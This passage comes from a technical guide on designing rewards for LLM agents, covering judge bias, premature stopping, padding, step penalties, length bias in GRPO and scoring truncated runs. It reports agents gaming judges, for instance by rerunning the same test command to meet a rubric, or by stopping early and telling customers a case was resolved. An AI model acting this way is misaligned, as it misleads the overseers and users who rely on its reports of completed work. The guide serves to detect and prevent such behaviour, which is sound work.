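A developer can isolate the effect of the closing message by swapping messages between runs. The judge scores the complete run and the cut run with a confident, detailed summary, then scores both with a brief one. If the cut run with the detailed summary scores higher than the complete run with the brief one, the summary is affecting the score more than the completeness of the work is.

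### Comparing each faulty run with its correct original

A judge can achieve high recall, the share of faulty runs it flags, by flagging almost every run. One of Mohammadi's judges, an 8-billion-parameter model, had 99% recall because it flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones.

Mohammadi tests the judge on 400 runs, of which 100 are correct and 50 have each of six faults. To make a faulty run, Mohammadi changes one step of a correct run and executes the edited tool calls again. The tool outputs are therefore genuine, and each faulty run is almost identical to its correct original. Mohammadi then measures paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags.

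Four of the faults leave the reply to the customer unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that received only the request and the reply had a recall of 34% to 76% on them, depending on the fault. But it flagged the original runs just as often, for a paired discrimination of zero, because its input was identical for a faulty run and its original. Recall varied because the judge flagged some kinds of reply more often than others. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, for example, but none of 50 correct runs in which the agent had passed an ineligible request to a person. In training, this judge would give an attempt that skipped the eligibility check the same score as one that made it, as long as the replies matched.

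Mohammadi then gave the same model every step and told it to check each one against the written procedure. It caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. With so few correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's flags would be false alarms.

The judge's instructions mattered as well as the information it received. When the judge received every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to, its paired discrimination on the same four faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The largest difference was on runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. The judge caught 6 of these 50 faults when asked about the reply and all 50 when told to check each step. Replacing a required step with a repeated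 one is similar to the padding that a bookkeeping judge has to detect.

The results for premature stopping were less reassuring. In the runs that Mohammadi cut short, the agent stopped before issuing a refund or passing the case on, and told the customer that it was looking into the request. The step-checking judge caught 48 of these 50 runs, and 44 of 50 when Mohammadi repeated the experiment with newer software. But when a language model handled 60 cases itself, the judge caught only 6 of the 13 runs that a program identified as ending early. In the other seven, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and replied as if it had resolved the case.

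The judge that read only the reply did better on those 13 runs, catching 11, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the program passed. The step-checking judge flagged 4 of the 47, all of which contained a repeated call. These numbers are small, and some of the flags on the 47 may have been right because the program couldn't detect two of the six faults. Still, the difference between 44 of 50 and 6 of 13 suggests that a judge can pass a test with obvious early stops and fail on the ones agents produce. Some of the cut runs in the test should therefore come from the agent's own failures.

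With the same model and prompt, the newer software also lowered the reply-only judge's recall on the four unchanged-reply faults from 34–76% to 20–26%. Developers should repeat the test whenever they change any part of the judging system, and also as the agent learns (see "Finding premature stopping and padding in a trained agent").

### Agreement bias on short and long runs

Andrade and colleagues tested judges on about 1,300 unedited runs. The agents used a web browser in the VisualWebArena benchmark, where they succeeded on 47% of tasks, or a desktop computer in OSWorld, where they succeeded on 22%. Each judge received a run's screenshots and actions and chose between success, partial success and failure. The researchers scored these choices against the benchmarks' checking scripts, which they had corrected for VisualWebArena.

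Every model tested approved too many failed runs, a tendency called agreement bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 94% of successful runs but also 45% of failed ones, and GPT-5, the most accurate judge, still approved 22% of failed ones. Taking the majority verdict from eight attempts barely helped, because a judge that wrongly approved a run usually did so repeatedly. Removing the "partial success" option made the bias worse.

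Andrade and colleagues found fewer wrong approvals on long runs, although a judge that prefers visible effort might be expected to give more. The table shows the average for three judges: GPT-4.1, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5.

| Length of run | Runs that succeeded | Failed runs approved | Successful runs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, 1–5 steps | 57% | 60% | 91% |
| VisualWebArena, 6–19 steps | 36% | 54% | 88% |
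| VisualWebArena, over 20 steps | 17% | 35% | 64% |
| OSWorld, 1–10 steps | 54% | 59% | 97% |
| OSWorld, 11–20 steps | 20% | 51% | 97% |
| OSWorld, 21–30 steps | 16% | 37% | 89% |
| OSWorld, over 30 steps | 2% | 11% | 67% |

Judges caught more failures in longer runs. Andrade and colleagues think this is because the agent in a long run has often gone badly wrong, for instance by opening one irrelevant application after another, which makes the failure easy to see. But the extra steps in a padded bookkeeping run all look competent, so these results provide little evidence about padding.

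In OSWorld, the judges' overall accuracy was 71% on the shortest runs and 89% on the longest, but higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make their judgments a better reward. Only 2% of the longest runs succeeded, so a judge that rejected all of them would have been right 98% of the time.

The incentive to stop depends on how approval rates compare across lengths. Suppose an approval earns a reward of 1 and the VisualWebArena rates apply to a single task. Stopping early without finishing would earn 0.60 on average, a long failed attempt 0.35, and a long successful one 0.64. Continuing would then earn more on average only if the agent's chance of success were above about 86%. The OSWorld rates give the same threshold. This is only an illustration, because the short and long runs come from different tasks, and the longest OSWorld group contains only about three successful runs. But it shows how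 a judge can encourage early stopping by catching more failures in long runs.

Andrade and colleagues' remedy, self-grounded verification, splits judging into two steps. The judge first receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people normally complete such a task. It then evaluates the run with that description available. For example, a judge of a bookkeeping task would have to write down that every payment needs an explanation before it read the agent's confident summary.

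On VisualWebArena, the remedy raised the share of failed runs that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected from 47% to 71%, but lowered the share of successful runs it approved from 90% to 84%. Some of the new rejections were defensible. For example, an agent might buy the first product it found without comparing prices, and the benchmark would count the run as a success because that product happened to be the cheapest. With the remedy, the break-even chances calculated above fall from 86% to 49% on VisualWebArena and 54% on OSWorld.

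The judge needs to write the description and the verdict in separate responses. When it wrote both in one response, it rejected only 49% of failed runs, because the description tended to match whatever the agent had done.

Andrade and colleagues also let the judge send the VisualWebArena agent back with feedback whenever the agent tried to end a run. With an ordinary judge, the agent's success rate rose only from 45% to 46%, but with self-grounded verification it reached 54%. This is direct evidence that a better judge can prevent some premature endings, though the experiment gave the agent feedback during its runs and did not train it.

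The bias may also get worse as an agent improves. The same Gemini 2.5 judge rejected 63% of failed runs from an agent that succeeded on a third of its tasks, but only 47% from an agent that succeeded on nearly half. Better agents probably make mistakes that are less obvious.

### Padding that satisfies a judge's criteria

Detailed criteria make it clearer what a judge should look for, but an agent can learn to imitate the behavior they describe. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to repair software and use a command line. The agents received an outcome reward based on tests and a further reward for completing each stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug or verifying a repair. A program checked the stage criteria where it could, and a judge assessed the rest. One criterion required repeated attempts to fix the code and test it again, but an agent could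 satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without repairing anything.

Wang and colleagues added six rules that a program applies to each step. For example, the program penalises the third consecutive run of the same command, as well as commands that do nothing or only print fixed text. It also penalises rerunning a command within a stage if the agent has changed nothing since. The rules can only lower a step's reward, so the agent can't collect extra reward by adding steps that obey them.

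Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 updates with and without the rules. The agent trained without them repeated commands 66.8% more often than the original model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with them. It solved 49.4% of the problems in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software issues, while the agent trained with the rules solved 56.0%. The original model solved 44.0%, so accuracy improved even without the rules and wouldn't on its own have revealed the increase in repeated commands.

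The padding appeared even though tests determined the outcome reward. When every attempt at a task fails, they all receive the same outcome reward, so only the stage scores distinguish them. The training code divides the differences by their spread, so even a small stage reward can have a large effect. A developer who relies entirely on a judge has no test-based reward to limit the problem on any task.

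Rules like these catch only the patterns someone has written down. An agent might evade the rule about repeated commands by making a trivial edit between two test runs. The bookkeeping company would need its own version of that rule, such as a penalty for matching the same payments again when neither the ledger nor the bank statement has changed.

### Requiring evidence before the agent can stop

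*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) replaces the judge's opinion about completion with a check that a program can perform. The method is called Evidence-Carrying Termination. Before the run, someone who trusts neither the agent nor its summary writes a contract. The contract lists the answers the task requires, the records that can support them, and the calculations the agent may use. During the run, the surrounding software keeps a ledger of tool calls and their results.

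To declare the task complete, the agent has to submit a certificate that gives each required answer, cites the tool results behind it, and names the calculation that produced it. The program then checks that:

1. the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger
2. no required answer is missing
3. the cited results exist, came from successful calls, and cover the right items and dates
4. repeating the calculation gives the same answer

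If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

Liu tested Evidence-Carrying Termination on synthetic data tasks, such as looking up values, adding them and comparing periods. Agents started either with enough evidence to finish or with some of it missing. The table compares the method with an existing controller, which uses simple rules to accept or reject an ending, and with a language-model judge that reads the whole run.

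| Method | Unsupported endings when evidence was missing | Wrongly continued when evidence was sufficient | Supported completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
| Language-model judge | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |

The judge was less likely than the controller to accept an unsupported ending, but it also sent back about a third of the agents that were ready to finish. Evidence-Carrying Termination made neither error. Of the 66 runs that started with evidence missing, 31 ended in a supported completion, compared with 26 under the controller. The other 35 ended without an accepted answer, so the method mostly replaced false claims of success with visible failures. It used about 4,650 extra tokens per run.

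The result is strong partly because the test suits the method. Most of the faults Liu introduced violate a condition the program checks, and every task had an answer a program could compute. The main comparison covers only 22 tasks and one agent model.

A certificate establishes only that the recorded tool results support each required answer under the contract's terms. The results could still be false, the software might not have recorded them faithfully, or the contract could have omitted something that mattered. In the bookkeeping example, the contract could require the difference between the ledger and the bank statement to be zero. The short run would fail this check however confident its summary was. But an agent would pass if it entered a fictitious correction for the missing amount or matched the payment to the wrong invoice for the same amount. A judge or an accountant would still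 have to assess those decisions.

Liu used the certificate to control when an agent could stop but did not test it as a training reward. A developer could require the certificate for the completion score, so that the agent couldn't earn that score with a summary alone. The agent would still need a separate way to report that it can't go on, and that report would have to score well enough to make honesty worthwhile. Otherwise, an agent that can't trace the payment may learn to invent the correction.

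## Setting a step penalty

A step penalty subtracts an amount from an agent's reward for each step or token it uses. Developers add one because steps take time and money, because agents sometimes get stuck in loops, or because a judge rewards padding. The penalty also increases the incentive to stop, since every extra step incurs it.

In the bookkeeping example, the judge gives 0.6 for stopping after step 5, 0.2 for a failed attempt and 0.9 for finishing. A penalty of 0.02 on each of the three remaining steps raises the break-even chance of finishing from 0.57 to 0.66.

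Part of this rise may be justified. If a step costs the company the equivalent of 0.02, the accountant should count that cost too, which raises her own break-even chance from 11% to 18%. Only the part of a penalty that exceeds the real cost of a step adds termination bias.

Rearranging the break-even formula gives the largest penalty at which an agent with success chance p still gains by trying:

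largest penalty per step = [p × (score for finishing − score for failing) − (score for stopping early − score for failing)] / extra steps

For the agent with a 40% chance, the limit is (0.28 − 0.40) / 3, or −0.04. A negative limit means the reward already favours stopping, so the developer has to lower the score for stopping early before adding any penalty. If the judge gave the short run 0.25 instead of 0.6, the limit would be 0.077.

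### When the judge's bonus for length varies

Suppose on some tasks the judge adds 0.05 to a run's score for every step, whatever the step achieves. Ten repeated checks then add 0.5, and a penalty of 0.05 per step cancels the bonus exactly. On a task where the judge gives no bonus, the same penalty raises the break-even chance from 0.57 to 0.79.

Halving the penalty to 0.025 doesn't solve the problem. Padding still earns 0.025 per step on the first task, and the break-even chance on the second is 0.68. If the judge gives short runs higher scores on a third task, any penalty makes that bias worse. A single penalty can only cancel a bonus that is the same on every type of task, so the developer has to measure the bonus on each one.

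The correlation between length and score is a poor measure of length bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But longer answers also covered more of the grading criteria. A model that wrote about 230 characters per answer scored 0.875 on average, while one that wrote about 520 scored 0.868. A penalty set to cancel the correlation would have penalised complete answers.

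*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this by holding correctness fixed. It scores three answers to each mathematics problem: a concise correct one, an incorrect one of similar length, and a correct one rewritten to be almost three times as long. The bookkeeping company can similarly compare each complete run with its padded copy from the judge tests. The padded copy's score minus the original's, divided by ten, the number of added checks, is the judge's bonus per padded step. The paper also cites evidence that existing corrections for length bias often overcorrect and harm performance.

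### Five penalty designs

In the table, c is the penalty per step, T is the number of steps, and N is the number of steps exempt from the penalty. The amounts are for c = 0.05 and N = 8, with a trusted check deciding which runs succeed.

| Design | Amount subtracted | Short run (5 steps) | Complete run (8 steps) | Padded run (15 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | c × T | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
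| Successful runs only | c × T if the run succeeds, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Free allowance | c × max(0, T − N) | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Late start | 0 until a chosen update, then c × T | 0, then 0.25 | 0, then 0.40 | 0, then 0.75 |
| Redundant steps only | c × number of redundant steps | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Only the free allowance and the penalty on redundant steps lower the padded run's reward without lowering the complete run's. The allowance requires knowing how many steps the task needs, and the penalty requires knowing which steps are redundant.

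All but one of the penalty experiments below used automatic checkers or known answers to determine success. The exception, *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used a learned reward for open-ended tasks.

### Charging for every step

In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several penalties while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They divided each response into steps of about 350 tokens. The averages in the table cover five benchmarks, including AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems.

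| Penalty | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Fixed amount per step | 25.2% | 49.1% | 2,250 |
| Excess length only, spread evenly over steps | 32.9% | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Excess length only, mostly on low-value steps | 33.9% | 53.4% | 3,486 |

The fixed penalty lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by seven points, to slightly below the model's 26.7% before training. On the easier MATH-500, it lowered accuracy by only two points. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, another hard set, hardly changed, so the losses did not follow difficulty exactly. Still, a developer who checked only easy problems would have missed most of the harm.

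In Li and colleagues' method, step rewards and penalties affect training only when the final answer is correct. If the fixed-penalty version kept this rule, then exempting wrong answers from the penalty did not protect performance on hard problems. A model that learns to take fewer steps on problems it can solve may also take fewer steps on problems that need more.

A reward can contain a step penalty without subtracting anything. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, trained tool-using agents on jobs made up of sub-tasks with known answers. They tried three rewards:

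- coverage, the share of required sub-tasks solved
- efficiency, the number of sub-tasks solved per tool call
- the harmonic mean of the two, which equals 2 × sub-tasks solved / (sub-tasks required + tool calls)

The number of turns exploded with coverage alone and dropped sharply with efficiency alone. Training collapsed in both cases but remained stable with the harmonic mean of the two.

The bookkeeping job shows why, if each of its eight steps counts as a sub-task that takes one call. Under efficiency alone, stopping after step 5 already earns a perfect score, so an agent gains nothing by continuing, even if it is certain to succeed. Under coverage alone, neither a failed attempt nor padding lowers the score. The harmonic mean of the two is 0.77 for stopping after step 5, 0.63 for a failed attempt that takes three calls, and 1 for finishing. An agent therefore breaks even with a 38% chance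 of finishing, and one with a 40% chance gains slightly by trying.

Penalising every extra turn can also suit how people will use the model. *Progress-SQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries over several turns, with a reward that shrank each turn. Without this decay, the model came to rely on long sequences of corrections, and its performance dropped. The evaluation allowed only one attempt, so the decay trained the skill being tested. An agent that may take as many steps as it needs might not benefit in the same way.

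### Charging only successful runs

A uniform step penalty is most harmful on tasks the agent cannot yet do. Suppose eight attempts at the bookkeeping task all fail and would receive the same reward without the penalty. With the penalty, the attempt that gave up soonest scores highest, so training makes giving up more likely.

Penalising only successful runs avoids this. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, used such a penalty to train a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, with hidden tests to decide success. A failed run receives 0, and a successful run that ends within the limits receives

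R = 1 if n ≤ N

R = 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N

Here n is the number of tokens the agent writes during the run, N is the number it may write without penalty, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of n beyond N adds the same amount to the penalty. If α were 0.1, the penalty would be 0.07 for a run of 2N tokens and 0.14 for a run of 4N tokens.

Kim and colleagues trained the agent in five rounds and introduced the penalty in the third, because the agent's reasoning was getting longer and more expensive to train on. The penalty limited this growth without noticeably harming performance. The share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified rose from 53.1% after the second round to 61.5% after the fifth, though each round also added new training tasks. Of the final agent's failed runs, 7% ended prematurely and about 91% involved reasoning errors. These figures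 don't show whether the penalty caused any of the premature endings, because there is no matching breakdown for an agent trained without it.

Kim and colleagues' training code divides reward differences by their spread, which would magnify even tiny differences in length when every attempt succeeds. To prevent this, the code discards any task on which all eight attempts have the same test result. It checks for this before applying the penalty, so length alone never determines which attempts the training favours.

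Penalizing steps only in successful runs no longer protects against premature stopping when a biased judge decides which runs succeed. Suppose the judge gives 1 to every run it approves and 0 to the rest, and it approves both the short run of 5 steps and the complete run of 8. Without a penalty, the two runs tie. With a penalty of 0.05 per step on approved runs, the short run receives 0.75 and the complete run 0.60. Even an agent that could always trace the payment would then get a higher reward by stopping after step 5. If a trusted check replaced the judge, the short run would receive 0 and the complete run would still receive 0.60.

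If the step penalty applies only to successful runs, every failed run must score below every penalised success, as in FrogNano, where failures receive zero. Using a trusted check only to decide which runs to penalise does not guarantee this. If the judge's original scores remained, the short, failed run would keep its 0.6, while the complete run would fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

### Giving the agent free steps

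A free allowance protects the hard step if it covers the steps the task needs. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) adjusts the allowance to the task, so that one requiring four tool calls gets six before any penalty applies. Without the efficiency penalty, its reward would encourage extra calls, because each is another chance to match a required step. Removing it lowered the overall result on three benchmarks by about nine points. At the same ratio, the eight-step bookkeeping job would get 12 free steps. The company could take the required number from its accountants' records, but it would need a larger allowance for months with more stray payments.

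*Bench2Robust* (2026) gives every task the same 12 free steps. Each further step takes 0.02 off the reward for a completed task, but this penalty cannot bring the reward below 0.3. An unfinished task earns at most 0.3, in proportion to the required actions it includes, so length alone never makes a long success score below a short failure. A separate factor lowers the reward when calls are repeated, and four identical calls bring it to zero.

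The study acknowledges that this reward has no positive term for stopping when a task is impossible, so its agents have to learn that behaviour from other parts of the training. An agent that honestly reports that a payment can't be traced would earn only partial credit.

Li and colleagues set the allowance at the median length of the agent's correct responses to each problem. This adapts to difficulty, but it relies on knowing which responses are correct. If a judge approved mostly five-step bookkeeping runs, the allowance would be five steps. The penalty is the excess as a fraction of the allowance, so the complete eight-step run would lose 3/5, or 0.6, for doing the work the others left out.

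The shape of the penalty for exceeding the allowance also affects when agents stop. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven rewards for agents with a stated allowance of tokens, tool calls or steps. One reward gave −1 to every run that exceeded the allowance, even if it succeeded, and 0 to failures within it.

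Suppose the bookkeeping agent has a 40% chance of finishing within the allowance and will otherwise exceed it. Under this rule, trying has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the agent is better off stopping. If runs over the allowance received 0 instead, the expected reward for trying would be 0.4.

Lamb and colleagues found that the −1 rule was generally best at keeping agents within the allowance. An S-shaped penalty that began at the allowance and grew with the excess was most often best at getting agents to succeed within it. Developers should therefore measure success as well as compliance, because an agent can comply by giving up.

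### Starting late or scaling the penalty to difficulty

Starting the penalty late gives the agent time to practise the hard step. If the judge gives the short run 0.25, a penalty of 0.10 per step raises the chance of success the agent needs to break even from 7% to 50%. An agent with a 40% chance therefore learns to stop if the penalty applies from the beginning. If practice first raises its chance to 60%, the agent still gains by trying the hard step after the penalty begins. But a delay cannot help if the judge gives the short run 0.6, because the agent then learns to stop before any penalty applies.

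Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that strong penalties on tool calls early in training may teach agents to avoid tools before they learn when tools are useful. They offer this as a criticism of earlier methods and don't test it directly. Their own method reduces the penalty on questions the agent often gets wrong, by multiplying the reward by

d + (1 − d) × exp(−β × extra calls)

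Here d is the share of attempts at the question that failed, β sets the strength of the penalty, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. With β = 1, a correct attempt with three extra calls keeps 17% of its reward if 14 of 16 attempts were correct, but 88% if only 2 were. The penalty therefore takes effect late in training without needing a schedule. In the first 25 or so updates, while the model was still often wrong, changing β made little difference.

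On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several documents, removing this penalty from a 7-billion-parameter agent raised its average tool calls from 1.99 to 3.49. The F1 score, which measures overlap with the known answer, fell from 54.1 to 51.2. Very large values of β could lower accuracy.

With a biased judge, this formula can penalise runs that complete the task. If the judge approved 14 of 16 bookkeeping attempts and most of them stopped after step 5, the task would look easy, and five calls would look sufficient. The complete run, with its three extra calls, would keep 17% of its reward.

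Agents can also stop using tools when tool use isn't penalized. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains models to use tools on video, tool calls fell from 2.5 per run to zero within seven updates. A developer who sees the same decline after adding a penalty should therefore repeat the training without it before concluding that the penalty caused the decline.

### Charging for redundant steps

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), the training code stores everything the environment has returned during the run and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever an action returns something already in the store. If all impossible actions return the same error message, the agent is penalized for every one after the first, even if it tries a different action each time. The paper's argument that this doesn't discourage useful exploration depends on the assumption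 that failed actions change nothing.

In the bookkeeping job, matching the same payments again would return the same list and incur the penalty. But the final check in step 8 might also be penalized, because it could return the same "totals agree" message as an earlier check even though the ledger has changed. A timestamp in the output would cause the opposite error by making every repetition look new. A rule based on whether the ledger has changed would avoid both errors.

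Li and colleagues estimate each step's value by measuring how much the step raises the model's log-probability of the correct answer. They call this gain g. When a response is too long, each step receives a share of the total penalty proportional to exp(−g/τ), where τ controls how strongly the penalty concentrates on low-value steps.

If a run contains eight useful steps with g/τ = 2 and ten repeated checks with g/τ = 0, the repeated checks receive 90% of the penalty, compared with 56% under an even split. In the experiment, this weighting reduced token use by a quarter relative to an even split, with the same average accuracy. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was lower, at 23.3% compared with 25.4% for the even split.

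A company without known answers would have to use a judge's estimate of each step's value. If the judge undervalued tracing the payment, step 6 would receive the largest share of the penalty.

### Penalising long messages

Some penalties apply to the length of individual messages, not to the number of steps. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with one penalty for long messages and another for tool errors. Each penalty can reach 0.5 per turn, and the length penalty reaches that maximum for messages over 2,048 tokens. The code then caps their combined effect at 0.25 and adds it to the training signal for the tokens in that turn. An agent can therefore take many short turns without incurring the length penalty.

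The error penalty could still discourage a hard step. If tracing a payment produces more failed searches than repeating old checks does, the penalty falls mainly on attempts at step 6.

The full training method achieved higher success than the baselines with both models tested, but the penalties were not the only difference between them. Ruan and colleagues also trained versions without the length penalty, without the error penalty and without both, and plotted each version's success during training. In the text, they draw conclusions about the combined method and do not attribute a separate gain to either penalty.

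One approach exempts the last turn from the length penalty, which is harmless when tests determine the outcome. But if a judge that favours long, confident summaries determines it, the agent could lengthen its final message, the one most likely to mislead the judge, without penalty.

Zeng and colleagues had this kind of problem with a learned reward. They trained models on mathematics and science questions with known answers, and on open-ended conversations that a reward model scored from −5 to 5. Each response contained reasoning followed by an answer. Without a length penalty, the answers on the open-ended tasks grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

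They added two penalties, each worth up to 2 points:

- The first begins when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and reaches its maximum when it is 2,048 tokens longer.
- The second begins when the answer exceeds 1,024 tokens. An answer of 2,000 tokens loses 1 point, and any answer over 4,096 loses 2.

With both penalties, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter than without the penalties. The comparison measured only length, so it doesn't show whether the shorter answers were better.

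The penalties also failed to control length when Zeng and colleagues trained on open-ended tasks alone. Reasoning and answers both grew sharply after about 50 updates, and the researchers stopped the run at around 150. The formulas allow this growth because an agent can avoid the first penalty by lengthening its reasoning along with its answers, and the second penalty stops increasing beyond 4,096 tokens. Growth was gradual when the training included questions with known answers, so a reliable reward on some tasks may have helped limit padding on the others.

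### Length bias from the training algorithm

An agent's runs can get longer or shorter during training even if neither the reward nor the penalty favours a particular length. A common cause is how the training code averages over tokens.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, computes a response's advantage by subtracting a baseline from its reward, as REINFORCE does, and dividing the result by the spread of rewards for that task. The original form of GRPO then divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) shows how this makes each token's weight depend on the response's length.

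The table gives the weight of each token in a 100-token response and a 400-token response when both are correct (advantage 1) and when both are incorrect (advantage −1).

| | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | +0.0100 | +0.0025 |
| Both incorrect | −0.0100 | −0.0025 |

Training reinforces each token of the short response four times as strongly as each token of the long one when both are correct, and discourages it four times as strongly when both are incorrect. GRPO with this averaging therefore favours short correct responses and long incorrect ones.

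The effect can train an agent to stop early even when stopping earns no extra reward. Suppose a judge approves both the short bookkeeping run, with 1,000 tokens, and the complete run, with 1,600. Their advantages are equal, but each token in the short run, including those in the message that ends it, gets 1.6 times the weight of a token in the complete run.

Whether runs get longer or shorter overall depends on how often the agent succeeds. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that high accuracy tends to make responses shorter and low accuracy tends to make them longer. An agent could therefore lengthen its runs early in training and shorten them later under the same reward. The paper finds the effect stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm. GSPO's updates come mostly from correct responses, so responses tend to keep getting shorter.

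One remedy is to remove the division by response length, as Lamb and colleagues do. Another is to average over all the tokens in the group, which gives each token the same weight before the advantage is applied. But *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that the relative influence of correct and incorrect responses then depends on their average lengths. If the incorrect responses are four times as long as the correct ones, they have four times the influence per response. When Ruan and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging without a length penalty, which one did better varied between repetitions of the experiment.

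To tell this bias from one in the reward, the developer can first score complete runs and their padded copies without training anything. Any difference in scores must come from the reward, because the training algorithm isn't involved. The developer can then train the agent twice with the same reward and data, once with the division by length and once without it. If the change in length disappears without the division, the division caused it.

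*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used a similar check. It compared training on correct responses with training on incorrect ones, and GRPO's length bias could have distorted the comparison. Repeating the experiments with a version of GRPO that removes the bias produced the same trends, so the bias did not explain the results.

Recording which parts of a response grow also helps identify the cause. Zeng and colleagues averaged over all tokens, so division by response length cannot explain their longer answers. Their algorithm also gave the reasoning and answer tokens in each response the same advantage, but only the answers grew, so the reward model is the more likely cause.

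## Setting a budget and scoring runs that are cut off

A step penalty discourages long runs, while a budget ends them. When the bookkeeping agent reaches its limit, the software stops it whatever state the ledger is in, and the training code still has to score the run. Both the limit and that score affect whether the agent learns to attempt the hard step.

### Why the training code needs to know what ended the run

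*Handling Time Limits*, a guide from the widely used reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, distinguishes termination from truncation. A run terminates when it reaches an ending that is part of the task, such as success, failure or the agent's own stop action. It is truncated when a condition outside the task ends it, such as a time limit the agent has no information about.

The difference matters most for algorithms that learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from each state. To update the value of a state, the algorithm adds the reward it has just received to the estimated value of the next state, a step called bootstrapping. It should leave out that estimate after a termination, because no more reward can follow, but keep it after a truncation, because the run could have continued. Older versions of the library reported both endings with a single "done"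 signal, and code that relies on this signal treats every truncation as a termination.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent would always complete the job after step 7 if it weren't cut off, earning 0.9. In three quarters of runs, it has wasted so many steps that it hits the limit right after step 7. A learner that treats truncation as final scores those runs as zero, so it values the state after step 7 at 0.225, the average of one 0.9 and three zeros. If stopping after step 5 earns 0.3, the learner rates stopping above continuing, even in runs with plenty of time left.

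*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives two remedies. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should receive its remaining time as an input. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the algorithm should bootstrap from the state where the limit cut off the run.

One of their examples shows the benefit of the first remedy. A car behind a slow queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead before time runs out. Waiting moves it forward 50% of the time, while overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. An agent that was given the remaining time adjusted how much risk it took to the time and distance left. Agents that weren't given the remaining time learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent with two steps left should report the unexplained payment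 instead of starting another search.

Showing the agent how much time remains can also teach it behavior that only makes sense just before the time limit. On the one-legged Hopper robot, the agent learned to throw itself forward as time expired, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall. If the robot will later run without that limit, the second remedy, bootstrapping, is better. In an earlier version of the paper, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper agents on runs of at most 200 steps and tested them on runs of up to a million. Agents trained with bootstrapping lasted the full million steps on seven occasions, while no agent trained without it got beyond 7,238.

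Bootstrapping needs a reliable value estimate. If the estimate for the unfinished ledger is again too high, at 0.8, bootstrapping would reward padding, because an agent that repeats its checks until the limit would receive 0.8, while one that stops would receive 0.3.

Many algorithms for training language-model agents, including REINFORCE and GRPO, have no value function and use the score of the whole run. The developer therefore has to choose a score for a truncated run or predict the score it would have received if it had finished. *Precog-RM*, the method in *Divergent Paths* (2026), predicts the final reward from the steps so far and uses the prediction as the score of any run it stops.

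### When the budget is part of the task

If a user will give the agent a fixed number of steps or tokens, the agent's input should show how many remain. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) uses a method that requires no training. It adds a short status block to the input at every round, listing how much of each tool's budget the agent has used and how much is left.

Small models may need training to use budget information. Lamb and colleagues told their agents the total and remaining budget at every turn, but untrained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters still struggled to succeed within budget. Training them with penalties for exceeding the budget substantially improved their success within it, including on budgets not used in training. It also worked better than training on task success alone with the same budget information in the prompt. In two of the test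 environments, the stop action uses part of the budget, so the agent has to save some for it.

Training under a limit can also make a model stop too soon. *BudgetThinker* (2025) reports that models trained with an earlier method, ThinkPrune, often left much of their token budget unused and ended their reasoning prematurely. Its own method inserts reminders of the remaining budget as the model writes. Its models used more of the budget and were 5.7% more accurate on average on two sets of mathematics problems, though accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 was about the same.

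A strong agent doesn't necessarily know how much budget it needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict upper and lower bounds on the budget they still needed, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between a model's strength and its budget awareness was only about 0.35.

### Four ways to score a truncated run

Suppose a complete bookkeeping run scores 0.9, an early stop scores 0.3, and an agent that keeps going will either finish or hit the limit. The break-even formula still applies, with the truncation score replacing the failure score.

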